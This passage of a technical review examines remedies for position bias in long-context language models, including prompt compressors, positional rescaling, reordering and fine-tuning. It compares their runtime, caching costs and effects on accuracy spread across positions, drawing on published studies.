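The best compressor raised the score of the model with the smallest window by nearly four points and lowered Qwen's by eight. Window size can't explain all of this difference, because LongChat also gained from CORE even though most of the texts fitted into its 32,000-token window. LongChat may have been bad at using long prompts. Every compressor made the strongest of the three models faster but less accurate.

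CORE shows that a compressor does not have to be slow. Its two small models take up about 40 MB, and it compressed the 37,500 tokens on the Jetson in 6.8 seconds, about half the time LLMLingua-2 took. The choice of compressor matters even more when a phone compresses a prompt before sending it to a model in the cloud. For 10,000 tokens on a Huawei Nova, CORE took 16 seconds and LLMLingua-2 took 182. The cloud model then added about 4 seconds in both cases. A cloud service is very unlikely to need three minutes to prefill 10,000 tokens, so compressing the prompt with LLMLingua-2 on the phone would probably take longer than sending it uncompressed.

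### More favourable timings

Zhao and colleagues report a much larger gain from compression in their paper on PoC, a method that picks the compression ratio to meet a minimum quality. Llama-3.1-8B took 5.28 seconds to process 32,768 tokens and 0.37 seconds after 5x compression, a 14.5-fold reduction. They weigh this saving against an overhead of about 29 milliseconds for each 512-token chunk, nearly all of it from running LLMLingua-2.

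A prompt of that length has 64 chunks, though. If the chunks run one after another, the overhead is 64 × 29 milliseconds, or nearly 1.9 seconds. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they can run together, nor which chip they used. The two assumptions give very different results:

| Compression ratio | Time for the main model | Overall speed-up, all chunks at once | Overall speed-up, one chunk after another |
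|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.56 s | 3.3x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 0.37 s | 13.4x | 2.4x |
| 10x | 0.15 s | 30x | 2.6x |

Kummer and colleagues' timings point to the lower figures. At 27.6 milliseconds per chunk, LLMLingua-2 would need about 2.6 seconds for 48,000 tokens if it processed the chunks in sequence, which fits their measurement of just under 3 seconds. They also found that its code handles the chunks one at a time after the model has run. Even if the compressor deleted the whole prompt, the speedup in this example could then be no more than 2.8x, because the compressor alone takes 1.9 seconds.

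A speed-up of 2.4x is still better than any Kummer and colleagues measured with vLLM, perhaps partly because the PoC test used slow serving software. In that test, the main model took 36 times as long for the full prompt as for a tenth of it. Counting operations with the earlier formula for linear and quadratic work gives a factor of only about 15 for a model of this size.

Compression also fails to save time in some cases where in theory it should. *Spectral-LSH* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a compressor that needs no second language model. It merges the vectors of similar tokens before they enter the main model, and its computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. The table gives times for Qwen2.5-7B, with uncompressed prompts longer than 8,192 tokens cut to that length. The last column shows how much worse the model predicted the next 64 tokens after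 compression, as a multiple of its perplexity with the full text.

| Method | Compressor | Prefill | Total | Perplexity multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | none | 0.74 s | 0.74 s | 1.0 |
| Averaging neighbouring tokens, 2x | 0.23 s | 0.43 s | 0.66 s | 2.4 |
| Averaging neighbouring tokens, 4x | 0.11 s | 0.21 s | 0.33 s | 3.0 |
| Merging similar tokens, 4x | 1.87 s | 0.22 s | 2.08 s | 3.2 |
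| Mixture of the two, 8x | 0.55 s | 0.10 s | 0.65 s | 43.6 |

Merging by similarity cut prefill by 70% but almost tripled the total time. Although the work of merging grows only linearly with the number of tokens, each token takes about a million operations by the paper's estimate. Simple averaging easily met the break-even condition but made the model's predictions worse.

### What changes to the position signals cost

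Rescaling leaves the prompt at its full length, so it can't save computation and can only add to it. Lv and colleagues timed the main methods with Vicuna-7B on a single H100, using the same attention software for every method and averaging over 500 questions from the standard test. The accuracies come from their ten-document comparison.

| Method | Time per query | Relative to unmodified | Average accuracy | Queries that repay the LPES search |
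|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.71 s | 1.0 | 59.9% | Never |
| LPES | 0.71 s | 1.0 | 63.6% | |
| Ms-PoE | 1.03 s | 1.5 | 63.5% | 135,000 to 180,000 |
| MoICE | 1.72 s | 2.4 | 63.3% | 43,000 to 57,000 |
| Attention Buckets | 3.38 s | 4.8 | 63.0% | 16,000 to 22,000 |

On this test, LPES was as accurate as Ms-PoE and MoICE, which need extra attention computations, and Attention Buckets, which needs seven parallel runs. LPES uses a fixed setting that adds no computation at run time. The method that used the most computation had the lowest average of the four.

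Lv and colleagues' method, LPES, instead does its extra computation before use, in a search that takes 3 to 4 hours on four H100s. That is 12 to 16 GPU-hours, or 43,200 to 57,600 GPU-seconds. LPES saves 0.32 seconds per query compared with Ms-PoE, so it needs 43,200 / 0.32 = 135,000 queries to make up for the shorter search and 180,000 for the longer one. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other methods. It makes MoICE look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the training that MoICE's routers need.

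Each generation of the genetic algorithm takes about 1,180 seconds, almost all of it spent running the model on test questions. With four control points, the search converged and stopped after nine of the twenty permitted generations, taking just under 3 hours. Running all twenty would take 6.6 hours and raise the break-even point against Ms-PoE to about 295,000 queries.

At 10,000 queries a day, a service that used LPES instead of Ms-PoE would save as much computation in two to three weeks as the normal LPES search uses. A researcher with 500 questions would do better with Ms-PoE, which would add less than three minutes in total. LPES never saves computation compared with the unmodified model, and its search takes 12 to 16 GPU-hours to gain 3.7 points of accuracy. Each new model also needs its own search.

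Retraining, like the LPES search, is done once in advance, but it takes far more computation. Training FILM-7B took 300 GPU-days, which is 450 to 600 times as many GPU-hours as the LPES search, though on older chips. That is reasonable for a developer who will serve the model billions of times, but not for a user with one set of documents. Methods such as PINE, calibration and Attention Sorting need no preparation, but they add between one and about twenty extra passes, or the equivalent time, to every query.

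### Why question-aware compression prevents caching

All these timings compare a compressed prompt with a full prompt that the server processes from scratch. For the many applications that send the same long text repeatedly, the fair comparison is with a cached prompt.

LongLLMLingua has to compress the same text afresh for each question. If one user asks about the warranty terms in a manual and the next asks about battery life, it keeps different sentences, so the two prompts diverge near the beginning and the server can't reuse its cache from that point on. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest compressing for a type of task instead of a single question, which would allow some reuse.

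The commercial providers' caching rules make this a serious drawback. OpenAI requires the entire beginning of the prompt to match and warns that summarising or truncating earlier text can reset the cache. Anthropic also requires an exact match and doesn't cache separate files or segments. Google Cloud's *context cache overview* describes automatic caching for Gemini that is on by default.

Providers offer large discounts for reusing stored text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing a text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse extends the period for free. Reading the stored text costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for at least 30 minutes, and 0.1 times to read it, or 0.05 times on GPT-6.2 Astra. These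 prices don't directly measure computation.

Suppose a program asks N questions about one text, and let 1 be the price of reading the full text once without caching. Question-aware compression at ratio r costs N/r, because it compresses the text again for each question. Caching the full text costs w + (N − 1)c, where w is the price of storing it for the first question and c is the price of reading it back for each later one. The table uses r = 4 and w = 1.25, and leaves out the cost of the questions, the answers and running the compressor.

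| Method | 1 question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no cache | 1.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Compressed for each question | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 25.00 |
| Full text, cached at 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 11.15 |
| Full text, cached at 0.025 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 3.73 |
| Compressed once, cached at 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 2.79 |

For a single question, compression is much cheaper than caching the full text. At the usual price for reading cached text, caching becomes cheaper from the eighth question, and on Claude Fable 5.2 from the sixth. Over many questions, a compressor that reprocesses the text each time would have to shorten it 10x to match a reading price of 0.1, and 40x to match 0.025. Caching leaves the text intact, so it cannot delete the answer, but it does not reduce position bias.

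The cheapest option for repeated use requires a compressor that ignores the question, such as LLMLingua-2, so that the program can compress the text once and cache the short version. But in the original tests of LongLLMLingua, using the question to choose documents improved accuracy more than all the other components combined. Using the question also prevents caching, because the short version changes with each question. OpenAI's current models do not cache prompts under 1,024 tokens, so the 748-token prompts that LongLLMLingua made from 20 documents would be too short to cache even if they repeated exactly.

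This loss matters little when a search system fetches new documents for every question, because only the instructions at the start repeat, and a sensible compressor leaves those unchanged. The loss is greatest for manuals, contracts, program code and long conversations, where the text stays the same and only the question changes.

Caching affects other remedies too. LPES uses fixed factors, so a server can reuse the cache as usual. With Ms-PoE, a new question can change the factors, which changes the keys and values of the whole text in later layers. Parallel context windows process each document separately, so a server could store each document's keys and values once and reuse them in any combination. This requires running the model oneself, because providers' caches work only when the beginning of the prompt matches.

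### The costs side by side

In the last column, "timed" means researchers measured the running time, and "counted" means the entry follows from the number of passes. "Unmeasured here" marks entries based only on how the method works. All the entries on caching are of this kind, because none of the timing studies described here tested a remedy against a cached prompt.

| Remedy | One-off cost | Running cost per query | Cached text after a new question | Basis for running cost |
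|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLLMLingua | None | Small model reads the whole prompt; shorter prefill | Lost | Timed |
| LLMLingua-2 | None for the user | Up to 3 s for 48,000 tokens; shorter prefill | Kept | Timed |
| Soft compression | Training with the main model | Encoder pass; shorter prefill | Kept if the encoder ignores the question | Unmeasured here |
| Reordering by relevance | None, or a short calibration | Scoring and a sort | Lost from the first moved document | Unmeasured here |
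| LPES | 12 to 16 GPU-hours | None | Kept | Timed |
| Ms-PoE | None | 45% more time | Lost if the head ranking changes | Timed |
| MoICE | Training the routers | 2.4 times normal | Kept | Timed |
| Attention Buckets | Search for bases | 4.8 times normal | Kept, in seven versions | Timed |
| CALIOPE | None | Almost none | Kept | Unmeasured here |
| Scaling one hidden-state channel | Search for the channel | Small change for the last token | Probably kept | Unmeasured here |
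| Attention calibration | None | About one extra pass per document | Probably kept for the final pass | Counted |
| Attention Sorting | None | One more prefill per sort | Lost at each sort | Counted |
| Averaging over orders | None | One pass per order | Kept, one version per order | Counted |
| Parallel context windows | None | Less attention work than normal | Kept for each document | Counted |
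| PINE | None | 2 to 8 times normal | Kept for the same set of documents | Timed |
| Reasoning before answering | None | Many more output tokens | Kept | Unmeasured here |
| Training on varied positions (FILM-7B) | 300 GPU-days | None | Kept | Same model design |
| Pos2Distill | Fine-tuning on as few as 250 questions | None | Kept | Same model design |
| New architecture | Training a new model | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Unmeasured here |

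## Whether the bias is removed or moved elsewhere

A remedy can raise average accuracy without reducing position bias, because three different changes can produce the same average. The remedy may raise accuracy mainly at the weak positions, which reduces the bias and is what users want. It may raise accuracy by a similar amount at every position, which leaves the bias in place. Or it may raise accuracy in some places and lower it at another position, on another task, or in another component of the system, such as the compressor.

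### Position spread before and after each remedy

Position spread is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across positions. At 4x compression with LongLLMLingua, GPT-3.5-Turbo's highest accuracy fell by 0.7 points and its lowest rose by 17.1, so the spread shrank by 17.8 points.

The table gives the spreads, in percentage points, and the average accuracies, calculated from published results where possible. The figures for compression come from Jiang and colleagues, those for the first four rescaling methods from Lv and colleagues, those for Pos2Distill from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, and those for PINE and RoToR from Yoon and colleagues. The remaining figures come from each method's developers.

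| Remedy | Model | Prompt | Spread before | Spread after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLLMLingua, 4x | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20 documents | 21.6 | 3.8 | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| LongLLMLingua, 4x | LongChat-13B | 20 documents | 16.1 | 10.4 | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| LLMLingua, 4x | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20 documents | 21.6 | 6.5 | 61.1% | 26.6% |
| Selective-Context, 4x | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20 documents | 21.6 | 24.3 | 61.1% | 28.7% |
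| LPES | Vicuna-7B | 10 documents | 15.0 | 10.4 | 59.9% | 63.6% |
| LPES | StableBeluga-7B | 10 documents | 9.0 | 8.8 | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| LPES | Vicuna-7B | 50 key-value pairs | 23.6 | 11.6 | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| Ms-PoE | Vicuna-7B | 10 documents | 15.0 | 13.6 | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| Ms-PoE | Vicuna-7B | 50 key-value pairs | 23.6 | 32.0 | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| MoICE | Vicuna-7B | 10 documents | 15.0 | 11.0 | 59.9% | 63.3% |
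| MoICE | Vicuna-7B | 50 key-value pairs | 23.6 | 30.0 | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Attention Buckets | Vicuna-7B | 10 documents | 15.0 | 13.0 | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| Attention Buckets | Vicuna-7B | 50 key-value pairs | 23.6 | 34.2 | 79.6% | 88.0% |
| CALIOPE, Moses setting | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 documents | 17.1 | 2.0 | 34.2% | 50.8% |
| Scaling one channel | Vicuna-7B-16K | 20 documents | 24.6 | 12.6 | 53.1% | 56.4% |
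| Scaling one channel | Llama-2-7B | 20 documents | 14.4 | 18.2 | 31.3% | 40.6% |
| Attention calibration | Vicuna-7B | 20 documents | 24.6 | 14.7 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| PINE | Qwen1.5-7B | 20 documents | 16.5 | 0.8 | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| RoToR | Qwen1.5-7B | 20 documents | 16.5 | 0.4 | 60.3% | 62.8% |
| Pos2Distill | Mistral-7B | 20 documents | 11.8 | 2.8 | 64.9% | 71.5% |
| Pos2Distill | Qwen2.5-14B | 30 documents | 8.1 | 3.4 | 67.8% | 71.1% |
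| FILM-7B | Mistral-7B | 32,000 tokens, mean of three tests | 56.2 | 13.9 | 47.3% | 85.9% |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in questions, prompt lengths and number of positions. The table does show that average accuracy and position spread often change independently. In four rows, the average rose while the spread widened.

LongLLMLingua made accuracy depend less on the gold document's position, but the effect was much smaller for LongChat-13B than for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models received prompts from the same compressor, so the difference probably comes from the models. LongChat still scored seven to ten points higher with the gold document first than with it later, even though the prompt was only about 750 tokens long.

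LPES on StableBeluga-7B, another open model, is the clearest case of accuracy rising while the differences between positions stayed about the same. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points at four positions and did not change at the last. The paper reports an average of 64.5% for LPES, but the five accuracies it lists average 63.8%, so the improvement is 0.9 points instead of 1.7. With 500 questions, that could easily be noise.

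A method can also flatten the accuracy curve by making the model less accurate. LLMLingua reduced the spread of GPT-3.5-Turbo by 15 points, but only because accuracy collapsed at every position. The average fell to less than half of what the model scored with no documents. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found a milder case when they trained Qwen1.5-7B on the text of its own best answers. The spread fell from 16.7 points to 3.2, mostly because accuracy at the first position dropped from 73.6% to 61.7%. The weakest position gained less than two points.

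Conversely, a wider spread can accompany a large improvement. On questions that need two documents, Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 14% with a spread of 4.4 points. LongFaith-SFT, an existing training method, raised the average to 44% and the spread to 5.9 points. The original spread was small partly because accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further in the bad positions.

### Gains in one place and losses in another

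On key-value retrieval with Vicuna, Attention Buckets raised accuracy by 5 to 23 points at the first five positions tested but lowered it from 73.4% to 65.8% at the last. The weakest position moved from a fifth of the way into the prompt to the end. MoICE also lowered accuracy at the last position, to 70.0%. With 500 questions, the 7.6-point drop with Attention Buckets is probably real, but the 3.4-point drop with MoICE could be due to chance.

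Whether this is a good exchange depends on the application. If the requested pair is equally likely to be anywhere, Attention Buckets gives about eight more correct answers per hundred. If a program always puts the newest record last and users mostly ask about that record, it gives about eight fewer. A developer also can't predict the loss from the method alone, because the effect varies between models. On StableBeluga, Attention Buckets raised accuracy at the last position from 79.4% to 89.2%.

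Methods that slow the decay of attention with distance often improve accuracy elsewhere in the prompt but reduce it at the end. With ten documents, both Ms-PoE and a single scaling factor lowered Vicuna's accuracy at the last position. When Wang, Xiong and colleagues ran Ms-PoE on Mistral-7B with 20 documents, accuracy at the last position fell from 64.9% to 61.5%. On Qwen1.5-7B, Ms-PoE lowered average accuracy across all positions from 61.2% to 59.0%.

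Losses can also appear on a different task. With the LPES factors that Lv and colleagues found on multi-document questions, Vicuna's score on questions about research papers rose from 22.8 to 33.4, but its score on summaries of television scripts fell from 18.4 to 14.4. MoICE lowered the summary score more, to 13.3. Both methods slightly raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same summaries, so the harm depends on the model, as it did with CALIOPE's less successful settings.

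There is better evidence that Pos2Distill's gains are general. The version trained on questions with one relevant document also improved answers to multi-hop questions, by 3.3 points on MuSiQue. The version trained on reasoning raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 62.5% to 64.1%. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also recorded attention as they moved the gold document from first to twentieth place, and the trained model's attention followed it. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the bias was removed than a gain on one benchmark would be, although the remaining spread of about three points may be either bias or noise.

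Their study of individual errors helps explain how training can do this with so few examples. When the gold document's position caused a wrong answer, the model's output usually differed from the correct one at only a few decisive tokens. In one example, the model wrote "M" where the answer began with "W", and when the researchers corrected that token by hand, it completed the answer correctly. A remedy may therefore need to change only a few token choices.

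### A test by an outside group

Most of the figures so far come from people promoting a remedy, their own or a rival one, but engineers at General Motors had a more practical interest. Their paper, *What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?* (Gupte, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), introduced GM-Extract, a benchmark built from 92 control variables in an automotive application. Each variable is one document in the prompt, with a name, a description, a data type and other fields, such as the command that sets it.

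Gupte and colleagues wrote the same information in two formats, as a list of fields and as a paragraph of prose. Each prompt held 25 lists or 22 paragraphs, about 4,000 tokens either way. They moved the relevant list or paragraph through the prompt and measured accuracy at every third position, asking each of ten fixed questions 50 times per position. A typical question asked for the data type of a named variable.

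They scored every output in two ways:

- The document metric checks whether the model gave the right document's ID number. If the model listed several, only the first counted.
- The variable extraction metric checks whether the requested content appears anywhere in the output.

A model can therefore give the right value but attribute it to the wrong document, which matters when a user wants to check the source.

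The tests covered Ms-PoE, the scaling of one hidden-state channel, and fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning data used the 82 variables that did not appear in the test questions. Evenly spread positions left the model weak at the start and in the middle, so Gupte and colleagues added 60,000 examples with the target in the middle to the original 60,000. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect:

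| Model and remedy | Lists, document | Lists, variable | Paragraphs, document | Paragraphs, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Ms-PoE | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Scaling one channel | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, unmodified | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Ms-PoE | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
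| Scaling one channel | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Vicuna is a version of Llama-2 tuned for conversation, so the two models have the same design and context window. All three remedies helped Vicuna with lists, but nearly all of them hurt Llama-2 in both formats. Gupte and colleagues suspect that the remedies interact badly with a model that has not learned to follow instructions. Some of Llama-2's drop in performance may also reflect badly formatted answers, because it often listed several document numbers.

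The format mattered about as much as the remedy. Writing the same facts as paragraphs raised Vicuna's document score from 0.35 to 0.63 without any remedy. Ms-PoE and channel scaling slightly lowered the score when the facts were in paragraphs.

The averages again don't show how the spread changed. Before any remedy, Vicuna's document scores on lists had a spread of 50 points across the six positions in the published results. Ms-PoE widened it to 62 points and fine-tuning to 59, while channel scaling narrowed it to 45. With paragraphs, fine-tuning raised Vicuna's document score at the tenth position from 0.39 to 0.86 but lowered it at the first from 0.83 to 0.69.

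FILM-7B, which An and colleagues trained on answers at random positions, did much better, with document scores of 0.83 on lists and 0.87 on paragraphs. But when Gupte and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, still well within the 32,000 tokens used in training, its score on lists fell to 0.52. The score was still perfect when the relevant document came first but ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 at the other five positions, a gap of 0.63 between the best and worst positions.

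FILM-7B's variable score on lists fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, so it could usually still repeat the content. The training seems to have improved the model's recall of text much more than its ability to tell which document the text came from. An and colleagues' own results fit this, because FILM-7B's largest remaining spread was in naming the Python function that contained a given line.

GM-Extract has serious limits as a measure of position bias. Repeating a question 50 times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's output but adds no variety to the questions. With ten questions, a single one can change the score at a position by ten points, about the size of Vicuna's gain on lists. The curves also had no consistent U shape. Vicuna's lowest document score on lists, 0.02, came at the fourth of 25 positions. The results also contain an error. The rows for FILM-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on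 the variable metric are identical in both formats, so one set is probably a copy.

Gupte and colleagues conclude that the problem is fundamental to how transformers distribute attention, because no remedy gained more than about 15 points. Their own data count against this, since Llama-3.1-8B, also a transformer, had document scores of 0.96 and 0.99 on the same prompts. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that a remedy's published gain may not carry over to another model or even to another layout of the same facts.

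### When the compressor makes the mistake

Prompt compression can make the main model's accuracy depend less on where the answer appears, because another program has already selected the text the model will process. That program can delete the answer. If a model misses a document in a full prompt, a second attempt, a longer chain of reasoning or a better model may still find it, but none of these can recover deleted text.

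The accuracy after compression is

s · a + (1 − s) · m

where s is the share of questions for which the answer survives, a is the accuracy when it survives, and m is the accuracy when it does not. Suppose the answer survives for 90% of questions, and the model is right 80% of the time with it and 30% without it. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%. This would be a large gain for a model that scored 55% with the gold document in the middle. For an application that already puts the gold document first and scores 76%, it would be a small loss.

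If s depends on the answer's position, the compressor reintroduces position bias. *MORSE* (2026) found this in compressors that process several texts in sequence, given the question. Changing only the order of the texts could substantially change which evidence was kept, and experiments that swapped pairs of texts supported this finding. One cause is what the paper calls information preemption, which roughly means that a text gets less credit for a fact that an earlier text already supplied. The proposed remedy is to compress the texts in several orders and keep the version that retains the most evidence, which adds computation to the compression step.

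LongLLMLingua scores each document separately, so document order cannot affect which ones it drops. But its token scores depend on the preceding text, so order can affect those.

Selective-Context seems to have a strong position bias of its own. At 4x compression, its prompts gave a spread of 24.3 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 22.3 with LongChat. LLMLingua's prompts, at about the same length and with the same main models, gave spreads of 6.5 and 3.5, so the main models' own bias cannot account for most of the difference.

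Components that handle the text even earlier have similar problems. Research reviewed by Schuhmacher and colleagues found that embedding models retrieve a text less reliably when the relevant content comes late in it. Soft compressors can also have this problem, which Tang and colleagues attribute to designs that insert summary tokens at fixed places or group neighbouring tokens regardless of meaning.

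A compressor can also introduce errors that have nothing to do with position. Lukauskas (2026), in *Lost in Compression*, tested compressors in ten languages, with more than 250,000 calls to eleven main models. The main test used 300 reading-comprehension questions that exist in all ten languages, so the content was the same and only the language changed. Each question had four possible answers, and models often guessed correctly without the text. Lukauskas therefore measured how much of the text's value survived:

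U = (accuracy with compressed text − accuracy with no text) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy with no text)

A score of 1 means that compression did no harm, and 0 means that the compressed text was worth nothing. In English, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.0% with the full text, 70.3% with none, and 85.7% after LLMLingua-2 had cut the text to about a third. U is therefore 15.4 / 26.7, or just under 0.58. The table gives U for five of the languages, first for GPT-5.4-mini and then for Claude Haiku 4.5:

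| Language | Target: keep 75% | Target: keep 50% | Target: keep 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.62 |
| Polish | 0.91 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.18 |
| Lithuanian | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.24 |
| Hindi | 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.46 | −0.03 / 0.26 |

With mild compression, most languages do about as well as English. At the strongest setting, English text keeps more than half of its value, while Chinese text gives GPT-5.4-mini slightly worse results than no text at all. The model's raw accuracy in that case is still 62.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might miss the failure.

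The compressor, not the main model, almost certainly causes the gap between languages. All eleven models did worse on average with compressed text in the other languages than in English. A newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, did no better than GPT-5.4-mini. At the 50% setting, performance in Chinese relative to English fell more for the four models from Chinese companies than for any of the others. With GPT-5.4-mini, simple methods that cut the text to the same length, such as keeping only its beginning, produced no comparable gap.

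LLMLingua-2 was trained on English meeting transcripts to choose which tokens to keep. It kept numbers more often in Lithuanian than in English (70% against 61%), so it was not simply deleting facts. Lukauskas suspects that it deletes the word endings that show who did what to whom. In a small test of sentences where these roles matter, accuracy after compression was 98.7% in English and 82.7% in Lithuanian.

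The first version of XProvence, a compressor that takes the question into account, was trained on texts in 16 languages and had no such gap with GPT-5.4-mini. The second version, trained on translated data, returned an empty text without warning for 92% of Chinese passages at its stricter setting. Its software treats a Chinese passage as a single sentence, so it either keeps or deletes the whole passage.

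In a harder test, closer to the conditions in which position bias matters, Lukauskas placed the relevant passage among seven distractors, for a total of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. LLMLingua-2 then cut the prompt to a third of its length. With GPT-5.4-mini, the compressed text was still useful in English, but in Lithuanian, Latvian and Polish it was no help or harmful. The user would still have paid for its tokens.

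The audit did not vary the position of the passage or include LongLLMLingua, so it cannot show whether compression evens out position bias in these languages. Its texts were also short, and most were translations from English, which may make the gap look smaller than it is for text originally written in these languages. The audit does show that a compressor can replace an error that depends on position with one that depends on language, much as the losses in earlier tests depended on the task. Many of these failures are easy to detect because the compressor keeps a sharply different share of the text than requested. Lukauskas recommends recording the share kept for each language.

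### Working around the bias

Reordering the documents raises a different objection because it leaves the model unchanged. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) argues that deleting text loses information and that tagging important text does not change how attention decays with distance. The second point also applies to reordering. The paper further argues that methods which adjust attention can only rescale a signal that RoPE has already weakened. It proposes changing the position numbers according to the question instead.

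One argument for reordering is that users need correct answers, whatever the mechanism. With 2x compression and reordering, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.2% wherever the gold document had originally been. Without reordering, it scored between 70.5% and 77.2% on the same compressed prompts, depending on the document's position. Users of a closed model cannot change its position signals anyway, and they could not tell from the scores with reordering that the bias was still there.

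A rough calculation partly supports both sides. With the full prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.7% with the gold document first and averaged 57.5% across the other four positions tested. If a program ranks the gold document first for 70% of questions and in one of the other four positions for the rest, expected accuracy is 0.7 × 75.7 + 0.3 × 57.5, or about 70%. The average over all five positions is 61%, so the program can be worth using even if it isn't very good at ranking.

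But the model still scores 57.5% on the other 30% of questions, barely more than the 56.1% it scored from memory. The bias now affects questions whose gold document the ranking program ranks low. Those are likely to be the harder questions, and a convincing distractor may take the best position instead. *Attention Basin* describes the wider choice as between unreliable rules of thumb and methods that need a lot of computation, though its own remedy also relies on reordering.

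Changing the model's internals does not guarantee that position bias is removed more completely. Attention Buckets alters position signals, but it still moved Vicuna's weakest position to the end of the prompt. In the one-pass sorting test, correcting the attention scores recovered only part of the benefit of repeatedly moving the documents. PINE removes the effect of document order, apart from ties, but it slightly lowered Qwen1.5-7B's average score. For a single question with one relevant document, a good workaround can therefore perform better than removing the bias.

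The case for changing the model is stronger when a question needs several documents. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B answered 38.4% of two-document questions correctly when the two documents were together near the end, and 26.8% when they were in sixth and fourteenth place. A ranking program can bring them together only if it identifies both, and the second may look irrelevant until the model has used the first. Pos2Distill raised these figures to 51.3% and 48.1% without having to identify either document in advance.

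Reordering is also impossible when the order carries meaning. A clause in a contract may depend on a definition many pages earlier, and a line of code may depend on the lines before it. In a long conversation, a later instruction may cancel an earlier one. A developer can still shorten such texts, but may delete something the answer depends on.

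## Whether the underlying problem is position or length

Models usually score lower on long prompts than on short ones, wherever the relevant text stands. A perfect cure for position bias would therefore recover only part of the loss. A subtraction shows how much:

total loss = (short − best) + (best − average)

Here "short" is the accuracy on a short prompt, "best" is the accuracy at the best position in a long prompt, and "average" is the accuracy across all positions in the long prompt. If a remedy made every position as good as the best, it would recover the loss in the second bracket. The loss in the first bracket, which combines the effects of length and extra distractors, would remain.

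The table applies this to the original results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and to the unmodified models that Zehle and Aßenmacher tested. For the last two models, the short prompt contains 20 documents, with the gold document in its best position.

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Short | Best | Average | Lost even at the best position | Lost to position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gold document only | 20 documents | 88.3% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 12.5 | 14.7 |
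| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 documents | 100 documents | 49.9% | 44.5% | 34.2% | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20 documents | 100 documents | 57.9% | 56.9% | 53.9% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Position accounts for more than half of the loss in all three cases. The method slightly overstates position's share, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high, but position clearly has its own effect. In a calibration run on 200 questions, Behera and colleagues held length and distractors fixed and moved the gold document from the middle to the front, which raised a transformer's accuracy by 11.5 points. Moving a sham gold document had almost no effect.

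This test only requires the model to find one fact. The relative importance of position and length changes when the model also has to calculate or reason with what it finds.

### Length without distractors

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against position as the main problem. They split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word.

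With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as without the essays, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In a simpler task, the model had to add up three of 50 listed variables. About 7,000 tokens of essays lowered its accuracy from 96% to 37%, while exact recitation fell by 8 points.

Reciting a text on request does not prove that the model retrieves it when solving the problem. The two runs were separate, so some of the errors could still be retrieval errors. Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

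- Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, which hardly distract. The losses were generally smaller but still ranged from 7 to 48 points with 30,000 spaces.
- They moved the evidence next to the question and put the spaces before both, so that the distance between evidence and question stayed the same. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17.
- They put the evidence back at the start and masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Only the distance between the two differed from the short prompt.

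The table gives the accuracies in the third experiment:

| Task | Llama, no gap | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
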